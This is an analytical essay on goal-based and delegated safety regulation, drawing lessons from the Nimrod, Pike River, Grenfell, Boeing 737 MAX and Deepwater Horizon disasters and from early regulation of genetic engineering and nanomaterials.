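On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed into a bay that contained a very hot pipe and had no automatic fire suppression.

Ministry of Defence regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. The ministry flew the Nimrods, paid for their safety case and approved it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, a ministry project team did the third, and the defence firm QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

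*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official investigation into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its executive summary (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and hid this from the ministry at the handover meetings. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

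According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the engineers and crews who worked on the Nimrods had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which, according to the Review, should have been taken as a warning.

Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence, since even a fleet with a 1 in 30 chance of such an accident each year would have a 36 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. Part of the record also predated changes to the aircraft and its use. BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF had flown the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s.

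The ministry could have known that safety cases tend to go wrong in this way. Lord Cullen, who had recommended them for the North Sea, reported in 2001 on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that railway companies left their safety cases to consultants and that auditors "tended to chase paper trails".

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving front-line crews a major role in writing them. He also wanted an independent airworthiness authority. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government agreed to create one. The Military Aviation Authority opened in 2010, though it is still part of the Ministry of Defence.

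### The Pike River mine

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and killed 29 men. The country's Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 followed most of the Robens Committee's proposals for legislation. It required employers to take "all practicable steps" to keep workers safe.

The Robens Committee had expected regulations and codes of practice to fill in the details. Instead, New Zealand scrapped its special mining rules when the Act came into force and did not issue detailed requirements on hazards such as methane until 1999. According to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012), the government never approved a code of practice for the industry.

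The Department of Labour had two mining inspectors for about 1,000 mines, tunnels and quarries. In the year to June 1997, inspectors visited each underground coal mine an average of 8.7 times. By the late 2000s they planned four visits a year, each lasting four to eight hours. The Royal Commission's second volume, *Proposals for reform*, notes that one inspector's ventilation training covered factories and warehouses. In February 2010 an internal group warned senior managers that the potential for a catastrophe was "very real", but the managers refused to hire a third inspector.

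Pike River Coal had never run an underground mine before. It had promised more than a million tonnes of coal a year by 2008 but had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total, so it badly needed money. It put its main ventilation fan underground, which no other gassy coal mine in the world had done. In September 2010 it began cutting coal with water jets, a method that releases a lot of methane, and offered workers a $13,000 bonus for meeting production targets.

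In the 48 days before the explosion, deputies and miners reported methane at explosive levels 21 times, and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times. Some workers bypassed the gas sensors that kept stopping their machines. Four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the board that gas was "more a nuisance and daily operational consideration" than a significant problem.

The inspectors assumed that Pike River was a good employer and did not examine its safety records. They were visibly dismayed when lawyers showed them examples of these records at the hearings. But they did know that the mine's official second exit, a 110-metre climb up a ladder in the ventilation shaft, was unusable. The company promised a new exit by mid-2011. The department thought this was too late but took no further action.

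Workers could not make up for the lack of inspectors. The department had no routine contact with workers' representatives, and one inspector couldn't recall an underground coal miner ever phoning about a safety problem. During a policy review between 2006 and 2009, unions asked for "check inspectors" to represent miners, but employers opposed the idea and the law still didn't provide for them in 2010.

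The Royal Commission recommended better mining regulations, a separate safety regulator, and check inspectors who could stop work when there was immediate danger. The government created the regulator, WorkSafe, in 2013, and Parliament passed a new Health and Safety at Work Act in 2015.

New Zealand has since loosened the 2015 Act. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026) explains that from April 2027 businesses with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only "critical risks", those likely to cause the most serious harm. Any business that follows an approved code will be treated as complying with the law on the matters the code covers. The responsible minister argued in the New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026) that the old system was confusing and distracted businesses from the risks that mattered.

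The country's safety professionals disagreed. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management's *Time to scrap the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026) predicted that the bill would bring more harm and more red tape, and cited the objections of two campaigners for the Pike River families. The Labour Party promised to repeal the changes, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Health and safety overhaul clears final hurdle, Labour vows to repeal* (2026).

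The exemption for small businesses would not have covered Pike River, because the company was too big and a methane explosion is a critical risk. The new status of codes matters more for hazards that change quickly. It gives industries a reason to write the codes that New Zealand lacked in 2010, but it could also protect a firm that follows a code after new technology has made the code outdated.

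### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand also replaced its prescriptive building rules with goals, in a code that took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the code's purpose was economic. The government hoped that freedom to innovate would make building more efficient.

The code required buildings to have "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. A builder could use a published solution or show that another method would work. The local council or a private certifier checked the plans and the work, and private certifiers depended on builders and owners for business.

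Builders were then putting up many Mediterranean-style houses with smooth cladding and narrow eaves or none. They often fixed the cladding directly to the timber frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. In the late 1990s many also used untreated timber, which the standards had begun to allow. Rain got in through cracks and joints, and the frames rotted. An official inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former senior civil servant, reported in 2002 and found failings throughout the industry.

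The political scientist Peter May analysed the affair in a 2003 article on performance-based regulation. He argued that a government that gives firms more freedom over methods has to hold someone more firmly accountable for results. New Zealand had given builders that freedom, but its goals were too vague to enforce easily, and responsibility was split among builders, certifiers, councils and a small national authority.

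Lawsuits did not fill the gap, because leaks often took years to appear, and by then the company that built the house might have closed. Private certifiers went out of business when insurers stopped covering them, and homeowners and councils paid much of the cost. Information also travelled slowly. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes weak feedback from the local authorities that administered the code, so the signs of a national problem were scattered among dozens of councils.

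*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the total liability. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives a high estimate of $33 billion, which assumes that 110,000 homes would each cost $300,000 to repair or replace.

The pace of change probably made the failure worse. Pundit's *Failing to Regulate for Death, Destruction and Waste* suggests that import controls and conservative regulation had kept many new building methods out of New Zealand. The country relaxed those restrictions just as builders were adopting unfamiliar materials.

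A new Building Act in 2004 ended the use of private certifiers, required councils' building departments to be accredited and introduced licences for builders. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new regime as more conservative but still performance-based. In August 2025 the government announced plans to make each party pay only for its own share of a defect, so that councils would no longer have to pay the shares of companies that had disappeared.

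### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to the outside of the building and climbed to the roof in under half an hour. It killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the tower with aluminium panels whose core was polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

English law required a building's external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that the Building Act 1984 also allowed ministers to issue practical guidance on meeting such requirements. The guidance on fire did not make clear whether its limits on combustible materials applied to the core of a cladding panel. It also accepted a surface rating based on small tests, which revealed little about how a whole panel would burn. Many builders and designers treated the guidance as if it were the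 law.

The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had been systematically dishonest. Arconic, which made the panels, had known since 2005 that they burned much more dangerously when folded into the shape later used at Grenfell, and concealed this. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test and didn't mention them when it reported the result. Under goal-based rules, a designer has to work out which materials are safe, and false test data make that very difficult.

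The architect, the fire engineer, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each thought checking the cladding was someone else's job. The council's building control department then approved the work without properly checking it. In England, councils competed with private inspectors for this business, and the inquiry found that many building control officers saw their role as helping the applicant.

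The Grenfell fire followed many warnings. In a 2001 test for the government, panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. After a fire at another London block, Lakanal House, killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked for clearer guidance, which the government had still not produced by 2017. Grenfell residents had complained about fire safety for years, and the body that managed the tower regarded some of them as troublemakers.

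*Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*, a report in the trade magazine Building, summed up the causes of the Grenfell Tower fire as government failure, slapdash construction and dishonest manufacturers. The UK government accepted all the inquiry's findings in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*. The inquiry made 58 recommendations, including a single regulator for the construction industry.

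Some reforms came before the final report. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, so a prescriptive rule now covers the hazard that the goal had failed to control. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a regulator within HSE that must approve the design of a high-rise residential building before construction starts. Those responsible for occupied towers must also prepare safety cases.

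In 2025, approval decisions that should have taken 12 weeks often took more than six months. Braithwaite had warned of a similar problem, that approving unusual plans would take time. The government moved the regulator out of HSE in January 2026. Reform was still under way in February, when ministers presented Parliament with an annual progress report, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026).

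### Which of the six conditions were missing?

| Condition | Nimrod | Pike River | Leaky buildings | Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable firm | Yes, but careless | Partly | Often not | No |
| Motive to act | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Accepted good practice | Yes | Mostly abroad | No | Unclear |
| Competent regulator with access | No | No | No | No |
| Independent voice | No | Weak | Weak | Ignored |
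| Feedback from precursor events | Ignored | Ignored | Slow | Ignored |

A competent regulator is the condition that failed regimes most consistently lacked. The other conditions partly depend on it, because a regulator can punish a careless firm, demand its incident reports and listen to workers or residents whom managers ignore. BAE had engineers who could find the Nimrod's faults, but no outsider made sure they did the work properly.

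Feedback failed even though there were warnings in all four cases. Pike River's methane records were alarming, but neither the board nor the inspectors studied them.

These cases can't show how often a missing condition leads to disaster, because they are all disasters. Many other firms with weak regulators and poor safety plans may have avoided disaster by luck. Inquiries also take place after the disaster, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Hindsight is a weak excuse for Pike River, where the department's own staff predicted a catastrophe nine months before it happened.

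### Did the law fail, or only its enforcement?

Defenders of goal-based law argue that all four governments had a sound approach and carried it out badly. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy largely agreed, calling the 1992 Act "generally fit for purpose". Australia's experience supports this view. Its states had also adopted Robens-style law but spent more on enforcing it. In 2008–09 New Zealand spent about A$19 per employee on safety regulation, compared with an Australian average of A$30, and its rate of work injuries and deaths was about a third higher. The two countries' industries also differ, so spending may not explain the whole gap.

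The Grenfell inquiry's first report concluded in 2019 that the new external walls broke the legal requirement. This goal-based requirement was strict enough to forbid what the contractors built, but nobody enforced it.

Critics reply that a regime that depends on strong enforcement should be judged by how it works with the enforcement it usually gets. Governments often cut inspectors to save money, and goal-based law may make this easier to justify. New Zealand's Department of Labour thought it had less to do because employers were primarily responsible for safety. The Royal Commission considered this a misreading of the Act. A general duty also appears to cover every hazard, so it is easy to overlook that detailed rules or codes are missing. Zuccollo and Hensen note that previous reviews of the leaky buildings blamed the performance-based legislation itself.

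The critics' argument depends on how much worse each kind of law gets when enforcement is weak. Suppose these were the yearly chances of a disaster in some industry:

| | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based law | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Prescriptive rules | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 |

If enforcement is strong half the time, the average yearly risk is 5.5 per cent under goal-based law and 3.75 per cent under prescriptive rules. Goal-based law is safer only if enforcement is strong more than about 77 per cent of the time.

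The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Weak enforcement plausibly harms goal-based rules more than prescriptive ones, because judging something like a mine's ventilation plan takes an expert. But prescriptive rules also fail when nobody enforces them. New Zealand's mining regulations required a second exit, and the department let Pike River operate without a suitable one. It also knew for a considerable time that another mine had only one exit, in breach of the regulations.

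The defence is therefore fairly convincing for Pike River, where more and better-trained inspectors could have used the existing law to stop the work. It is weaker for the leaky buildings, because the legislation created a market in which certifiers depended on the people they were checking. The Nimrod regulations had a similar flaw, since they left the ministry to approve a safety case for its own aircraft. Better inspectors would have helped in both cases, but the law also needed to make them independent.

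## How do firms come to control their regulators?

New Zealand's mining inspectors failed at Pike River largely because there were too few of them. Regulators also fail through regulatory capture, which happens when an industry has influenced their decisions to favour its own interests. Extra money should help an under-resourced regulator, but it might only make a captured one more efficient at serving the industry.

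### What counts as capture?

After a disaster, someone nearly always alleges capture, often on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should show:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that a critic could prove it wrong;
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
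- that the industry intended this, and did enough to cause an appreciable part of the change.

The requirement to show intent and action rules out much of the usual evidence. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a son who argued bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered. Detectives should investigate the son, but a jury shouldn't convict him on the argument alone. Scholars have made this mistake by treating a letter from 1892 as proof that railroads controlled the federal railroad commission. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while gradually coming to see things the railroads' way, but his prediction isn't evidence of how the commission acted.

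The public interest is hard to measure. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could use the laws Congress has passed as a benchmark.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if not. Older theorists mostly worried about rules that kept out new competitors. In safety regulation the bigger danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They accept that their test for capture will miss some real cases, because intent is hard to document.

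### Jobs, information and shared outlook

Firms can threaten a regulator with lawsuits or give money to politicians who then pressure it. They can also hire its staff. This "revolving door" is hard to police because firms can influence officials without making a deal. An official who sees lenient colleagues get industry jobs can infer that being lenient would improve their own chances of getting one.

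Most criticism of the revolving door has rested on anecdote, as Chicago Booth notes, but Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, used data on Australian nursing-home inspectors. They found three separate attitudes that are often grouped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough. They then tested whether each attitude was associated with having worked in the industry or hoping to work there.

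Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But the other two attitudes were predicted by hoping for a future industry job, not by having held one. The revolving door explains some leniency, but a ban on hiring from industry would address only part of it. The study measured attitudes, which may differ from what inspectors do on a visit. Inspectors who already like the industry may also be more likely to want a job in it, so the ambition may not cause the attitudes.

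Technical regulators get much of what they know from the firms they regulate, so a firm can influence their decisions just by choosing what to tell them. Regulators who deal with the same firms every day may also start to think as the firms do without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this counts as capture only if the firms deliberately brought it about.

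Large firms sometimes benefit from strict rules. A rule that costs every firm $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 per cent from one with $50 million. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested in 1992 that big American textile companies had stopped objecting to a cotton-dust standard because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could equally explain why the standard survived. Opponents of AI regulation make a similar accusation against the largest AI developers.

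### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner design. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft best. Those employees represent the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and review new or safety-critical designs itself.

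By late 2013 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification plans for the new 737 MAX. It had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016 and all 91 by March 2017, according to The Columbian. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, as Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did delegated work, or about 32 for each person in the FAA office.

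The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Part of American aircraft law is goal-based. The manufacturer has to show that failures with worse consequences are less likely. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only about once in a billion. Reclassifying a failure from major to catastrophic makes the reliability requirement 10,000 times stricter.

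Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote in 2020, and a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's Office of Inspector General, show how little of this reached the FAA:

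| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Test pilot takes over ten seconds to respond | No sign that anyone heard about it |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra cost, certification work and training | Early briefings give few details |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asks to remove it from the pilots' manual | An official agrees, unaware of the change |
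| June 2016 | A delegated employee raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Hears nothing |
| Summer 2016 | Flight tests continue | Test pilots know about the change, but key safety engineers do not |
| January 2019 | Boeing answers questions after the first crash | Engineers review MCAS in detail for the first time |

Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself but later delegated the final approval to Boeing. The FAA engineer who recommended this did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

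### Did Boeing capture the FAA?

The House Transportation Committee's staff attributed the 737 MAX crashes partly to "regulatory capture". A 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had serious weaknesses and did not give Boeing staff doing delegated FAA work enough independence. An international panel concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

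The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. The FAA was supposed to examine new and safety-critical systems itself, but it delegated one of those examinations to Boeing. The June 2013 minutes show that Boeing employees wanted to avoid closer scrutiny. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

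But this is mostly evidence of deception. If Boeing had fully controlled the FAA, it wouldn't have needed to hide anything. Better evidence of capture is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. A manager can have sound technical reasons for overruling a specialist, but the FAA's staff saw a wider problem. In a draft 2020 survey, 43 per cent of those who responded thought the agency delegated too much. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegated staff, 39 per cent reported "undue pressure".

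If this was capture, it was probably weak capture, because the public was almost certainly better off with the FAA than without it. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

### Reforms since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. It also restricts the delegation of critical new features and lets the FAA fine supervisors who interfere with delegated staff.

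A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing still inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the grounded MAX could fly again. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and two were still open in mid-2026. One of those two was to update the rule on adding new technology to older aircraft models, as Boeing did with MCAS.

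The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final check on each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month.

The FAA has since relaxed these controls. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). Before doing so, it checked, among other things, that Boeing had banned interference with delegated staff. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the work to Boeing in July 2026. By then the production limit had risen to 47 aircraft a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying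 its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

The alternating weeks gave the FAA something to compare Boeing's work with, which regulators seldom have. But both sides knew whose week it was, and the trial covered only finished aircraft of an approved design, so it is weak evidence of how Boeing would handle another novel system. In November 2026, the inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

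### Deepwater Horizon

Detailed rules do not prevent capture, as American offshore drilling shows. The government regulated it mostly through technical rules until 2010. In April that year, the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, policed the safety of oil companies, but it also leased them the seabed and collected billions of dollars a year from them. Stopping a well for safety reasons therefore delayed revenue that the agency was responsible for collecting.

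The industry had several ways to influence the agency. Government investigators found that inspectors at a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Many of the technical rules adopted standards that the industry's trade association had written. Companies also opposed a requirement to run safety management programmes, which stayed voluntary until after the disaster.

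A newspaper columnist called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP", the company drilling the well. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of a plausible accusation that needs more proof. The gifts don't show that the industry changed any decision about this well. The campaign against mandatory safety programmes is stronger evidence, because companies got the outcome they openly sought. But many politicians and voters also wanted more drilling. Christopher Carrigan argues in a chapter of the same book that critics were too quick to blame capture. An agency that neglects safety because the government wants oil revenue may behave just like a captured one.

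### Which remedies might work?

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government split the Minerals Management Service into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. Britain had made a similar change after Piper Alpha. Such a split removes a conflict of interest inside the government, but the safety regulator still depends on the industry for information. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, yet the FAA still relied on Boeing for information when it approved the 737 MAX in 2017.

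Rotating inspectors should weaken the friendships and shared outlook they develop with the firms they inspect. The American nuclear regulator, for example, limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant. But inspectors take their knowledge of the plant with them when they leave, and rotation doesn't reduce their hopes of getting a job in the industry. Makkai and Braithwaite's results suggest that a waiting period before officials can join a firm they regulated would help more, though it could also discourage skilled people from joining the regulator.

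Outside experts can challenge a firm's analysis, but this helps only if the agency's managers listen. The FAA already had specialists who objected to Boeing's designs. An agency could require its managers to explain in writing why they overruled a specialist, and send the explanation to an independent body.

The regulator could also redo a random sample of the delegated work. If one of the 91 MAX plans covered MCAS and the FAA had reopened 10 at random, it would have had an 11 per cent chance of picking that plan. This is low, but Boeing could not have reduced it by downplaying MCAS.

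Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see everything the regulator sees. In the 737 MAX case, those groups would have seen the same incomplete documents as the FAA. Pilots' unions were well placed to question the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, but they didn't know MCAS existed. A duty to disclose, and a safe way for delegated staff to report concerns directly to the regulator, would probably have helped more.

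### Are goal-based regimes more exposed?

Goal-based regimes are probably more exposed to capture through information, because the regulator has to judge the firm's own argument. If the regulator's engineer accepts a weak safety argument, the file may look much like the file for a good one, and these files are often confidential.

Capture is also harder to prove under goal-based regulation. Carpenter measures capture against the law itself, but a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" doesn't fix a level of safety, so a regulator's gradual shift towards the industry can look like ordinary judgement.

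Prescriptive rules are more exposed to capture while officials are writing them, as the American offshore standards show, but critics can read a published rule and campaign against it. Nobody has measured whether prescriptive or goal-based law leads to more capture overall. British and Norwegian offshore regulators have judged companies' arguments for decades, and serious leaks have become rarer, so the risk is manageable when the regulator has its own engineers.

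The risk is greatest with new technology, because regulators who know where the dangers lie in a familiar design may need the firm to tell them which new features matter. Gates reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes in the MAX, and that Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

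## What happened when the hazard was new and changing fast?

The FAA misjudged one new feature on a type of aircraft it had known since the 1960s. Regulators had far less experience with gene splicing, nanomaterials, complex mortgage securities and self-driving cars. In all four cases, governments left much of the responsibility for controlling the danger to the people creating it. This approach worked well for gene splicing and very badly for mortgage securities. With nanomaterials and self-driving cars, it mostly left regulators without the information they needed.

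| | Main rule | Who checked | Revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Containment to match the estimated risk | Local committees and the funding agency | 1978, 1980, then often | No known outbreak from the early experiments |
| Nanomaterials | Voluntary reporting | Nobody could demand a report | Binding US rule in 2017 | Most materials unreported |
| Investment banks | Capital based on the banks' own models | About 25 US officials | No tightening before the crash | All five banks failed, sold themselves or changed regulator |
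| Self-driving cars | Voluntary self-assessment | Nobody | New guidance every year or two | A death in 2018, then compulsory crash reports |

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some planned to use genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

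They agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the danger. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment still had to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. Each university set up a biosafety committee to review its own scientists' experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would follow them.

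Britain regulated genetic manipulation under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which already covered laboratories. From August 1978, anyone planning a genetic manipulation experiment, in a company or a university, had to notify the Health and Safety Executive and an advisory group of scientists, trade unionists and members of the public. Ministers needed only a short set of regulations to add this requirement, which supports the Robens Committee's view that broad duties work better for new technology.

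The British group soon adopted a way of rating experiments that the biologist Sydney Brenner had proposed:

risk = chance the organism gets into someone × chance the new gene works there × chance its product does harm.

Multiplying invented figures of 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 gives a risk of 1 in 100 billion. If weakened bacteria survived a thousand times better than expected, the risk would rise to 1 in 100 million. The scheme's main benefit was to show researchers which numbers they needed to measure.

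The measurements were reassuring. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it did not settle in their guts. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and found that these bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so an animal gene that got into a bacterium by accident would seldom work.

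The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was slow at first to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research. The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, so proposals to revise them looked like attempts to break them. NIH finished the first major revision in December 1978. It relaxed the rules again in 1980 and repeatedly over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt. Other countries did much the same. The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

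The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the system worked, because the experiments proved much less dangerous than people had feared. A careless system would probably have had the same record. It is more impressive that the rules started strict and loosened only as evidence came in.

Compliance was less consistent. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment that his university had not approved. NIH withdrew some of his funding.

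In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked several hundred of the local committees for their minutes. Many could not produce useful minutes, and some had hardly met. Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis in its laboratory in 2006, and later paid a $1 million penalty. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax.

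Those two incidents involved natural germs, so they are better evidence about laboratory safety than about gene splicing. But in December 2019 a researcher's air hose came loose at a University of Wisconsin laboratory that was studying an engineered bird flu virus. Nobody fell ill. The university did not tell NIH until February, although the guidelines call for such incidents to be reported immediately. Local committees know their laboratories well, but they belong to institutions that want to keep their grants and avoid bad publicity.

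### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, at most about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. A familiar substance can be stronger or more reactive at this size, and may also be more toxic. UK Government (2009) said there was no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed anyone. It also described an experiment in which some carbon nanotubes, injected into mice, produced reactions similar to those caused by asbestos. Asbestos diseases develop slowly, so the lack of known victims in 2009 was weak evidence that nanomaterials were safe.

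Britain ran a voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. It received only 11 submissions according to *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (Denison, 2009), or 13 by the UK Government's count. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended compulsory reporting. It also wanted a legal duty for companies to report any reasonable suspicion of harm, with some protection from prosecution if they did. The government rejected the new duty and preferred to design another reporting scheme. It said it would reconsider compulsory reporting if industry ignored a voluntary scheme.

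The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its own voluntary programme in January 2008 and contacted over 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies agreed to work on new safety tests. EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported, and very few submissions included toxicity studies.

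EPA nevertheless said the programme "can be considered successful", because it had learned a lot about how companies used and handled these materials. That is generous, since the programme was supposed to provide the evidence for assessing risk. The final count was 31 companies and 132 materials, according to a 2010 report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress.

The response was poor because a company that volunteered data might bring regulation on itself, while a competitor that kept quiet risked nothing. Environmentalists and others had urged EPA to prepare compulsory rules as a backstop and to limit the basic programme to six months, but Denison complained that it did neither.

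A compulsory reporting rule took effect in August 2017 (EPA, *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*), nine and a half years after the voluntary programme began. The rule required each company to report only once, and by May 2025 it had produced just 90 notifications (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*).

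Companies submitted fewer reports under the compulsory rule than the number of materials they had reported under the voluntary programme. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the rule exempts substances without novel properties and those that companies have already reported as new chemicals. But they suggest that a compulsory rule achieves little if it is narrow and late. France's compulsory register, which opened in 2013, received thousands of declarations in its first year. It covers distributors as well as manufacturers, and applies to quantities as small as 100 grams a year.

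The most useful American control was an older law that requires companies to notify EPA before they make a new chemical. EPA has reviewed almost 300 such notices for nanomaterials since 2005, and has often responded by limiting how companies can use the material, requiring protective equipment or ordering tests. Companies had a reason to provide information because they could not lawfully start production without it. The weakness was that, as GAO explained, a nanoscale version of a chemical already on EPA's list, such as titanium dioxide, did not count as new.

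### Investment banks

Investment banks borrow heavily to buy securities. A bank's leverage is the value of its assets divided by its capital, the part of that value that belongs to shareholders. Bear Stearns, one of five big American investment banks, had leverage of about 33 before it collapsed, so a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital.

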